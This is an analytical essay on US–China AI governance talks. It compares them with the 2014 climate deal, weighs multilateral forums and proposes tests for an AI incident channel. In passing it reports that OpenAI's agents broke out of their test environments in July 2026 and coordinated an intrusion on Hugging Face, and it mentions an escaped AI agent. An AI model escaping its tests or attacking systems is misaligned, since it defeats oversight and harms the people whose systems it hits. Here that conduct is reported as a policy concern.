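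Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Paris had a 70 per cent chance of success without the announcement and an 85 per cent chance with it. That increase would be well worth nine months of negotiation. Even so, if the announcement never did harm, about 82 per cent of the successes that followed it (70 of every 85) would have happened without it. Interviews with Indian, Brazilian and South African negotiators could test the claim better than the recollections of the people who made the deal, because these negotiators could say what they had planned to offer before 12 November and what they changed afterwards.

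### Copenhagen and the HFC deal

Agreement among a few large countries does not always help. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the Danish hosts showed a draft to 40 or 50 countries. Someone leaked it, and governments that had never heard of it were furious. On the last afternoon, Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. In under an hour, they agreed on some international review of developing countries' reports and on registering national pledges with the UN.

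The full conference then refused to adopt the resulting accord and only "took note" of it. Some countries disliked its contents, and island states wanted a stricter temperature goal, but many also resented receiving a finished text in the final hours. The next year's conference, in Cancún, adopted most of the accord's ideas after everyone had had time to discuss them.

An agreement on HFCs went better. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases that manufacturers adopted for air conditioners to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In June 2013, Obama and Xi agreed to use the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to phase down HFCs. The treaty's members agreed to the phase-down in October 2016 by adopting the Kigali Amendment.

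Obama and Xi had a great deal of help in bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Micronesia and Mauritius had already proposed it in 2009, and other governments still needed more than three years of persuasion after the two presidents agreed. The treaty was also unusually well suited to the task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success on ozone to a clear scientific consensus, the availability of substitutes, and financial and technical help for poorer countries. The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet many of their original obligations.

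| | Copenhagen, 2009 | HFCs, 2013 | Joint announcement, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the deal | US, China, India, Brazil and South Africa | US and China | US and China |
| What they agreed | A text for every country | Which treaty to use | Their own targets |
| Time for others to respond | Hours | More than three years | Thirteen months |
| What followed | The conference "took note" | Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |

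The three cases suggest that a bilateral deal spreads more easily when the two countries commit only themselves, other governments already have somewhere to negotiate, and those governments have time to change the result. It also helped that the United States and China came from opposite camps, because wording that both could accept had a fair chance of satisfying their allies, unlike a text by the United States and Europe. Three cases can't establish a rule, however, and people may have forgotten bilateral deals that led nowhere.

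### What happened to the commitments

The American target depended heavily on one president. Obama could not get climate legislation through Congress, so he based the target on existing law and executive action. The political scientist David Victor told Goodell that it wasn't clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". The Supreme Court froze Obama's power-plant rules in 2016, and they never took effect. American emissions in 2024 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, so the country almost certainly missed its target for 2025.

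President Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office and, in December 2024, set a target of cutting emissions to 61–66 per cent below 2005 levels by 2035. Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

China did not use either US withdrawal as a reason to leave. In September 2020, six weeks before the first withdrawal, Xi promised to make China carbon neutral before 2060. In 2025 he announced that it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10 per cent from their peak by 2035, less than many climate experts had hoped for. The target covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Dialogue Earth reports that the two countries had promised each other targets of that kind in November 2023, after one of the interruptions to their climate talks. China therefore set the kind of target it had promised, even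 though the United States had already announced its second withdrawal.

China's decision to continue is encouraging for anyone who wants a bilateral pledge to outlast a change of government, but China had its own reasons for it. It leads the world in solar power, wind power and batteries, and gains customers when other countries give up fossil fuels.

### What carries over to AI

According to an article in China-US Focus, Washington believes the two governments argued fiercely over climate change and cybersecurity before reaching practical cooperation, and can do the same with AI. The writer thinks AI differs significantly from those issues and says American technology sanctions damage the atmosphere for dialogue.

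AI presents almost the same "you first" problem as climate. Bessent dismissed a pause because China would not join it, and American senators made the same argument about carbon in 1997. If both governments announced a precaution on the same day, each would find it harder to use the other as an excuse.

In some ways AI should be easier than climate. The two countries have only about two dozen frontier laboratories, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, whereas cutting emissions requires changes in millions of power stations, factories, vehicles and homes. India, Russia and Brazil are also unlikely ever to matter as much in AI as they do in emissions, according to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*. That is truer of the frontier than of open-weight models.

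Governments also have a more direct reason to act on AI than on climate change. The benefits of cutting carbon are spread across the world, so every country is tempted to let others do the work, whereas a country that tests AI models protects itself. But China could build an export industry while cutting carbon, and no comparable industry yet profits from slower or more careful AI development.

AI most obviously lacks a comparable treaty process that could adopt wording agreed by the US and China, though existing forums may have some use. Stern and Xie had a framework convention from 1992, annual conferences and a deadline. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* looks to climate treaties as a model for AI, but the climate process was slow. Tech Policy Press points out that governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and that its core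 emissions pledges still aren't binding.

AI also moves faster than climate diplomacy did. Getting from Kerry's question in January 2014 to the Paris Agreement took 23 months, more than three times the average lag between Chinese and American models. A promise about a particular level of capability could be out of date before other countries had finished discussing it.

Progress on AI risk is also harder to measure than progress on emissions, which governments can estimate from the fuel a country burns. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* compares AI with a naval treaty and concludes that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do and permitted research can look the same as forbidden research. This is a strong objection to limits on capability, but a much weaker one to a promise to pass a reporting rule or require a test.

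The biggest difference between climate and AI is the military stakes. A country that breaks a climate promise may get somewhat cheaper energy, but one that secretly breaks a limit on AI might gain an advantage in war. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel thinks a better parallel for the AI race is China's nuclear build-up, in which Beijing appears to be seeking parity before it will discuss controls. The climate announcement is therefore a poor guide to whether the two countries would accept limits on frontier models, but a better guide to whether they would agree on precautions that each would want anyway.

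*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one hypothetical way an agreement between two countries could expand to many. It begins with a joint declaration by the two presidents, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Like the 2014 targets, this promise would commit only the countries making it. But secret cyberattacks, unlike emissions, don't appear in annual statistics, so other governments would have trouble telling whether either country had kept its promise.

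Paired domestic rules would be closer to the 2014 model. The two countries' AI rules already differ, much as their climate pledges did when the United States promised to cut its emissions and China promised that its emissions would peak. In The Indian Express, Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but their rules give no outside evaluator ongoing access during a model's development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that kind of access for American laboratories. Washington could announce that it would require outside evaluators at its leading developers, and Beijing could announce that it would make its guidance on safety checks during training compulsory. Neither would have to copy the other's system, and a third country could choose its own version.

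Such an announcement would need preparation at home. Stern writes that Obama gained leverage abroad when he was seen to act on climate domestically, but the current American scheme for pre-release access to models is voluntary. The announcement would also need a negotiator with authority and time. Stern says he and Xie met more than a hundred times, and that early on the Chinese kept asking whether he was "the right guy". Bessent has the authority, but he also runs the US Treasury and negotiates over tariffs.

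Shared wording may be the easiest part of the 2014 announcement to copy. Other countries could write a published definition of a serious AI incident into their laws, provided they had time to amend it, much as negotiators wrote the announcement's phrase about national circumstances into the Lima and Paris texts.

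## Choosing between a two-country channel and multilateral forums

Those countries would need somewhere to discuss the definition and propose changes. Climate negotiators had a single treaty process for this, but AI has at least half a dozen forums. Several are less than a year old, and none has the full support of both Washington and Beijing. Some could do parts of the bilateral dialogue's work, and they are better suited than the dialogue to a few tasks.

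### The forums in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all the UN's regions. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all 193 member states. According to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), the panel writes an annual report for the Dialogue to discuss. Neither body can make rules. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel has a three-year term. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

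The UN Security Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

A separate series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and continued in South Korea, France and, in February 2026, India. UNB describes the results of the first three as non-binding pledges. In November 2024, government testing bodies set up a more technical forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members share research and compare ways of testing advanced models. China was not a member, and Brookings considers its absence unfortunate.

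The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, works on AI with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under their Hiroshima reporting framework, companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks. Officials updated the framework in May 2026. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents at their June summit in Évian, but their final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

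China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the newest of these forums. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and global governance. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Experts at a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments. They also said few African countries had taken part, which is hard to reconcile with the ten that signed.

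Smaller groups are also forming. Someone at the G7 summit suggested a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. Washington already leads Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories cooperate on supply chains, and Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran.

| Forum | Members | What it produces | US position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
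| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; 193 states | Scientific reports and discussion | Sent working-level officials to Geneva; rejects UN control | Wants the UN to be the main channel |
| AI summits | Vary with the host | Non-binding pledges | Signed in 2023 but not in Paris in 2025 | Signed in 2023 and 2025 |
| Network of safety institutes | US, allies and a few others | Shared research and testing practice | Founding member | Not a member |
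| G7 and OECD | Mostly rich democracies | Company reports; a system for classifying incidents | Member | Not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | A founding agreement so far | Not a member | Founder and host |
| Smaller groups | Vary | Supply-chain declarations; open-source proposals | Leads Pax Silica | Proposed the BRICS community |

### What the two governments say they prefer

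In September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun named the UN as China's preferred main channel for global AI governance. In the same answer, Xinhua reported, he called exchanges with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. Beijing evidently does not see the two as alternatives. It had already stressed the UN's role at the Geneva talks in 2024, according to Project Syndicate.

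China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the September Security Council meeting for a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, with technical standards and arrangements for responding to emergencies, according to the Russian technology site CNews. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly.

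Beijing's practice does not fully match its stated preference. It set up the Shanghai organisation outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) also quotes Guterres as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". That counts against a two-country arrangement, and arguably against one with 29 members.

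The UN Dialogue would also be poorly suited as the main channel for military AI, because it covers only civilian uses. Guterres complained that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military uses (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Even if Washington accepted Beijing's preference in full, the two governments would need another place to discuss human control of weapons.

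Washington objects more bluntly. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying at the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He proposed that other countries instead build their own AI systems on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). At the Security Council in September, he said that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) also quotes his warning that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance".

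American conduct roughly follows that warning's distinction between meeting and governing. The United States opposed the UN Dialogue at a Security Council debate the day before its launch in 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It still sent a White House adviser to speak at the first session. It also belongs to the network of safety institutes and wants to compare testing methods with China. It objects mainly to bodies that could tell American companies what to do.

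Each position suits the government that holds it. Global limits would restrain the United States most because it is in the lead. China gains a sympathetic audience at the UN, where many governments put getting help to build their own AI capacity ahead of safety. Just Security observes that Beijing developed its image as a champion of multilateralism in opposition to American export controls. These motives don't make either argument wrong, but they suggest that both governments are more likely to support a narrow technical proposal than a new authority.

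### Which forum suits which job

The table below compares the bilateral talks with three kinds of multilateral forum. The ratings are judgements about how these bodies work now, and several ratings could change if the bodies' mandates changed.

| Job | US–China talks | UN panel and Dialogue | Safety institutes, G7 and OECD | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of an incident within hours | **Best between the two:** agreed channel, but unproven | **Poor:** the Dialogue next meets in May 2027 | **Fair:** allies already have secure contacts, but China is outside | **Poor:** no US membership and no announced alert system |
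| Exchange test methods | **Good:** both have leading developers, though secrecy limits detail | **Weak:** too many participants for sensitive methods | **Best now:** testing bodies already work together | **Unproven:** no published testing programme |
| Assess scientific evidence | **Weak:** outsiders may suspect a political bargain | **Best:** experts come from every region | **Good:** members have technical staff, but mostly from one camp | **Unproven:** no published assessment |
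| Set general norms | **Limited:** can set an example, not bind others | **Best for acceptance:** every state can take part, but agreement is slow | **Fair:** like-minded members can agree sooner | **Limited:** could persuade its members |
| Verify limits | **Necessary:** most compute is in these two countries, but neither has offered inspections | **None yet:** no inspectors | **Partial:** some members supply chips or chipmaking machines | **Poor:** the largest owner of compute is absent |
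| Give a voice to states that bear the risk | **Poor:** only two have seats | **Best:** equal seats for all | **Poor:** most developing countries are outside | **Fair:** many members are developing countries, but China hosts |

Speed is the strongest argument for a direct channel. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, four days after the UN Dialogue's first session ended and ten months before the next one. The Security Council can meet at short notice, but a meeting of 15 governments is a poor way to share details of an unpatched software flaw. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* says that officials designed many UN procedures "in an era of telegrams".

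It is not yet clear that the bilateral channel is faster. In November, Bessent described his plans for it without saying whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). When Trump and Xi met nine days later, officials still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. For now, the "best" rating applies only to the channel's design, because nobody has shown publicly that a message would get through.

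OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council he wanted a broader network of secure channels linking governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A hospital could then get a technical warning without waiting for two finance officials to speak. This network would probably expose more secrets than a line between two duty desks, so governments might use it to send instructions to defenders and keep sensitive explanations for the bilateral channel.

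Test methods pose a different problem, because two groups may develop them separately. The safety institutes have their network, and in July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might also split over technical standards for AI agents. If that happened, a developer could choose whichever test its model was more likely to pass.

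The institutes could reduce this risk by inviting a Chinese laboratory to one joint exercise, using published tests, without making it a member. Each government could say in the bilateral talks whether it objected. Washington would risk little by running a published test alongside Chinese experts, and both sides would learn whether they got the same result from the same model.

The UN panel has an advantage over either government as a source of scientific evidence, because not all of its members answer to the US or China. It can also work faster than its annual report suggests. About two months after the Hugging Face attack, it published a brief explaining how the agents had broken out of their tests and coordinated the intrusion. That would have come too late to help the defenders, but it is quick for a scientific body with members around the world.

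A yearly report alone would soon be out of date. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, so it would grow to about three to eight times its starting length in a year. Short briefs are therefore at least as important as the main report. The panel also has to win trust. Tanner and colleagues cite a critique by five researchers who argue that the panel's first report does not establish its independence.

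The UN's large membership makes it hard to agree on general norms. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". If each of 193 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 14 per cent. With two governments that each had only a 40 per cent chance, the chance that both would accept it would be slightly higher, at 16 per cent.

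The UN can do more than this calculation implies, because real governments influence one another and the General Assembly can vote instead of seeking consensus. But a norm adopted over US opposition would have little effect on the companies that own most of the world's AI compute. A narrower norm might avoid that problem. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries start with something all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

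No existing forum can verify a limit on compute. A small group that could plausibly do so would include the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But the most important chipmaker, TSMC, is in Taiwan, and Beijing would not accept Taiwan's participation as a government. Pax Silica avoided a similar difficulty by having Taiwan endorse its principles in a separate statement. Negotiators might deal with TSMC as a company, but inspectors would still need help from Taiwanese officials.

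The UN Dialogue is easier to defend on representation. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives and only seven belonged to all of them, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) notes that developing countries have full standing at the Dialogue rather than observer status. Representatives of 170 countries came to Geneva, but attending does not give a country much time to speak. Three minutes for each delegation would have taken eight and a half hours of the two-day meeting.

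### Starting with two countries, or with everyone

MacCarthy and Schonander proposed in a July commentary for Brookings that the talks start with the two countries and widen later. Once American and Chinese experts were meeting regularly, regulators from other countries could join, and the dialogue could become what the OECD calls a trans-governmental network. They want the dialogue to stay purely advisory and separate from both the Shanghai organisation and any US-led coalition.

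Starting with bilateral talks and adding other countries later is quick to begin and makes the fewest demands on governments that distrust each other. It fails if Washington and Beijing reach a private deal that nobody else accepts, as a few large countries did at Copenhagen in 2009. It can also fail if the talks never expand, since two governments used to confidential talks may see no advantage in admitting others. And if China suspends the dialogue over Taiwan, every other country has to wait longer to join. Publishing a date for consulting other countries would help with the first two problems but not the third.

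Starting with multilateral talks would give more governments a reason to accept the result. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that governments develop a UN-anchored roadmap in stages. At the Security Council, Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Under either proposal, countries such as Australia or Kenya could help write the result.

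Given Washington's position, multilateral talks risk deadlock. The participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. If they are right, bilateral talks may need to come first.

Deadlock also encourages forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to the forum it expects to be most favorable. Washington could turn to Pax Silica and Beijing to Shanghai. Smaller countries can also choose between forums, and one that belongs to both groups, as Kazakhstan does, may avoid backing a safety rule that either sponsor dislikes.

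### Dividing the work

The remaining option is to use several forums at once and give each the work it does best. Governments are already doing something close to this. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China agreement on incidents and the UN's universal processes as proceeding in parallel. Baerbock argued in July that countries need not wait for all 193 UN members before acting together. One expert at the July discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies rather than create new frameworks.

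Under such a division, Washington and Beijing would run the urgent channel between themselves. Testing institutes would compare methods, the UN panel would assess evidence, and the Dialogue would let other countries comment on definitions that affect them. This arrangement is the easiest to reconcile with both governments' stated positions because no government would have to give another authority over its developers.

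The typical failure of a two-country channel is duplication. The OECD already has a system for classifying AI incidents, California law requires companies to report four categories of risk, and the US–China channel still needs its own threshold for incidents. The same intrusion might count as an incident under one definition but not another, so officials could disagree about whether incidents were rising because they had counted different things. Governments can manage this problem when they want to, as New York and California have by coordinating their definitions.

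Dividing tasks between forums also lets governments deflect questions and can leave some topics uncovered. If other countries ask at the UN about an escaped American AI agent, Washington can say that the matter belongs in a confidential channel, and if Washington asks about a Chinese model, Beijing can say that it belongs at the UN. Military AI might not be covered in either forum, because the UN Dialogue excludes it and trade officials run the bilateral talks. Each task therefore needs a named forum that is responsible for it, even when other forums also discuss it.

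On balance, it is better to divide the work between the two-country channel and multilateral forums than to require that one come first. The United States and China can set up an incident channel without anyone else's permission, and a scientific panel can explain an attack without waiting for a US–China agreement. The order matters mainly for the definition of an incident, which the two countries have to agree on before they can use their channel and which other governments may later want to adopt.

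If Washington and Beijing published a draft incident definition by the end of January 2027, after Trump and Xi meet in Miami, other countries would have about three months to study it before the UN Dialogue's session in New York. Countries had far more time between the 2014 climate announcement and the Paris conference, but an incident definition gives them much less to agree on. If the two governments miss that session, the Dialogue may not exist to discuss a later draft unless the General Assembly renews its mandate.

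## Judging whether the talks have succeeded

If the United States and China published a draft definition of an AI incident in January, anyone could read it and see that they had made progress. Governments more often claim success on vaguer grounds, such as a friendly atmosphere or a promise to meet again, and they usually choose those grounds after the meeting.

A spokesperson who can choose the measure of success after the talks will nearly always have something to announce, even if the talks were useless. If there are ten possible signs of progress, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of appearing after useless talks, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

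A better criterion specifies, before the meeting, what evidence would count as success and by what date. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Nobody can test that promise, because it sets no deadline that they could miss.

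### Outputs, outcomes and effects

Political scientists who study international regimes, the rules and institutions that states set up to manage a shared problem, usually separate three levels of result. Arild Underdal, who worked mainly on environmental agreements, called them output, outcome and impact. For the AI talks, an output is an agreed text or a communication channel. An outcome is a change in conduct, such as a government sharing a warning it would once have kept to itself. The impact that matters is a lower risk of disaster.

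The eight results that Xinhua lists from the September summit include both outcomes and outputs. The joint investigations and dozens of arrests it reports on narcotics are outcomes, while the dialogue and channel on AI are outputs.

Effects are the hardest to observe because serious incidents are rare. If the chance of an incident is 10 per cent a year, there is a 59 per cent chance that five years will pass without one, even if the two governments never talk. Anyone judging the talks within a few years will therefore have to rely mostly on outcomes.

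Even a kept promise can mislead. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because the agreements ask for little that they would not have done anyway. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the talks, which may differ from what happened before them. Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz turned this comparison into a score in 2000:

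score = (*A* − *N*) / (*B* − *N*)

The score is (*A* − *N*) / (*B* − *N*), where *A* is what states did, *N* is what they would have done with no agreement, and *B* is the best they could have achieved together. Suppose ten AI incidents cross the border between the two countries, and the developer's government warns the other side within a day in five of them. If it would have done so in two without the talks and could have done so in at most eight, the score is (5 − 2) / (8 − 2), or 0.5. If it would have done so in four without the talks, the score falls to 0.25, even though it gave the same number of warnings.

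Helm and Sprinz applied their method to European agreements on air pollution and found that the agreements had helped but fell well short of the best possible result. The method's weak point is *N*, which nobody can observe. Asking officials to estimate *N* before a meeting would at least stop them from adjusting the estimate afterwards to make the result look better.

Participants' own accounts are not enough to show that talks have succeeded. In a 2007 study for RAND, an American research institute, Dalia Dassa Kaye described how unofficial (Track II) security talks in the Middle East and South Asia could affect policy. Participants must first change their own views, then their ideas must enter the debate at home, and finally governments must adopt them. Participants who say they learned a great deal are describing only the first step. Officials are closer to policy decisions, but Treasury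 negotiators still have to persuade the agencies that deal with AI developers.

### Why another meeting proves little

After the September summit, AFP judged that the promise of further dialogue between the leaders was perhaps the biggest result for both sides (CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Bessent said in November that the leaders' meetings were "historic in their frequency" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). But two of the four meetings planned for 2026 coincided with the APEC summit, hosted by China, and the G20 summit, hosted by the United States, so Trump and Xi would probably have met at those even without an AI dialogue.

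Some invented probabilities illustrate how little evidence another meeting provides that the talks are working. The starting probability that the talks are changing conduct is one in three, roughly the record of earlier dialogues. The chance of another meeting is 95 per cent if the talks are working and 80 per cent if they are not. The last column applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence.

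| What happens | Chance if the talks work | Chance if they don't | New estimate that they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meet again | 95% | 80% | 37% |
| They miss a promised meeting | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| They publish a shared definition of an incident | 50% | 10% | 71% |

A missed meeting is much more informative than one that takes place, so it is important to define beforehand what counts as a meeting. The September texts did not define this, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promised exchange to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which would probably have taken place anyway.

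### What people said beforehand would count

Several analysts set a low bar for November. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no major breakthrough but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. VOA, which interviewed both, reported that experts would consider an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices a success.

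These are sensible expectations for a first meeting, but the 2024 Geneva talks would have met most of them and were still followed by a two-year halt. A conversation is a useful test of success only if someone also checks what the participants did as a result.

Catherine Thorbecke, in a column in The Korea Times, sets two further conditions. Each side should be able to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, and the talks should stay separate from the economic contest. The second condition has held up better than one might expect, given that trade negotiators run the dialogue. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September proposal left out chip export controls. Two months later, Washington tightened those controls just before the Shenzhen summit. The Treasury, which leads the dialogue for the United States, directed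 and wrote the new rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint. This suggests that Washington was not trading chips for safety promises.

The investor Stephen Wu proposed the most demanding test in comments to AFP, carried by The Straits Times. He asked whether the text would define an incident, which might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Neither answer has been published since Shenzhen.

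The two governments' own standards are less exact. Outsiders could check whether the talks met Bessent's stated aims only if the governments reported on the talks. According to Global Times, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the key was to take concrete action to implement what they had agreed. By that standard, an announcement alone would not count as success for Beijing either.

### Tests for the incident channel

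A working channel should pass five tests, and officials could prepare for four of them without waiting for a real incident.

| Test | Evidence that would pass | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of an incident | Both governments confirm the same wording | None |
| Named and staffed ends | A named office on each side, with technical staff on duty | None |
| Domestic reporting duties | Developers must tell their government about the incidents the channel covers | Partial |
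| Rehearsals | Regular test messages, some at night or on holidays | None reported |
| A call answered in a political crisis | A reply while the two governments are in open dispute | No opportunity known |

Officials who agree on a definition may still apply it differently. Before using it, the two duty desks could each decide which of the same ten fictional cases they would report. If both were guessing, they would agree on about five, and the chance of agreeing on nine or more would be about 1 per cent. The cases they disagreed about would show which words to change.

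For staffing, Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that technical experts could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The experts would need a quick way to reach their superiors. Sisson thought that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, and a duty officer cannot arrange that alone.

The reporting duties count as partly met because California has reporting rules for AI developers and, since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Neither set of rules was designed for the US–China channel, and China's were written for damage to networks rather than for an AI agent that leaves its test environment and harms nobody. Each reporting duty also needs a test of whether it works, such as whether a company reported the next incident before journalists did.

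Rehearsals mostly show whether the equipment works and the staff know what to do. Twelve answered test calls in a row would be encouraging, but the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The calls also wouldn't show whether an official would answer against the wishes of an angry leadership.

The governments could agree to keep making test calls during disputes, to learn whether the line would work in a crisis. A dispute may arise soon. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to strain relations, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If Beijing answered a test call the morning after it retaliated, or Washington answered one the morning after new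 sanctions, that would be better evidence than a year of calls in calm weeks.

### Tests for a statement

A statement about human control has no duty desk to call, so judging it requires different questions:

- Does the commitment appear in both governments' texts?
- Does it go beyond existing policy?
- Did an order or a budget follow?

The first question identifies claims that only one side has made. In May 2026 the White House said that China would buy more than $17 billion of American farm products a year. China had not confirmed this when Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared the two accounts. Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst quoted there, considered such differences minor. He thought Beijing probably wanted its purchases to look like a response to genuine demand rather than a concession. His explanation is plausible, but a government that leaves a promise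 out of its own text can later drop it with little consequence.

New policy is hard to recognise because governments often describe an old position as a new agreement. The reader has to compare the wording of the statement with each government's earlier policy. A statement can still be useful if it is new for only one side.

An executive order counts as evidence that the talks succeeded only if it concerns the promised conduct. On 29 September, four days after the Washington summit, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order implemented the only part of the White House's summit text that Beijing had not adopted, and Trump had wanted the change anyway.

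### How four results score

The table gives one point for yes, half a point for partly, and zero for no or for a lack of public evidence. The same three questions can be asked about the Geneva meeting and the September channel, since both produced official accounts.

| Result | In both texts? | Beyond existing policy? | Order or budget? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No commitment in either | No | No | 0 of 3 |
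| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | 1½ of 3 |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | None published | 2 of 3 |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No | Partly | None published | ½ of 3 |

The Geneva talks fail even the weak test of leading to a second round, which the two governments never held under Biden. The talks may have helped officials prepare the nuclear statement issued six months later, but no public record shows that they did.

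The nuclear statement gets half a point for novelty because it was new mainly for China. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Beijing had not publicly made a comparable commitment, so the talks' clearest contribution was to put China's position on record. Congress included a similar principle in the defence act it passed in December 2024, but the presidents' statement probably had little to do with that, because the act takes most of a year to draft.

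The September channel does best on these questions, and the evidence that it came from the talks is also the strongest. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September. When Stanciuc reported the proposal the next day, Beijing had not said whether it would accept, but within a week the Chinese text included a channel. Neither government could have created one alone. However, the channel scores only half a point on the five tests for a working channel, and that is for reporting duties that predate it. By early December the governments had been working on it for just ten weeks, so it is unfinished rather than failed. They may also have settled details in private.

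The November account scores lowest of the three results that contain a commitment. Bessent's interview is the only public source for a military commitment. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese readout promises greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. Its phrase about human control is too broad to earn a point for appearing in both texts.

Whether the commitment is new depends on which of Bessent's versions one uses. A human role in "any military decisions" would go beyond the Pentagon's existing policy, but requiring a person to be involved in launching a "major military operation" probably would not. China had already told a UN arms conference in 2021 that weapon systems using AI should remain under human control. If the promised action plan repeated the commitment and named the defence ministries responsible for carrying it out, the score could rise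 quickly.

Weighting the questions equally is a matter of judgement. Someone who cares only about conduct would look at the last column before the score and find no result in any of the four rows.

### A break-even sum

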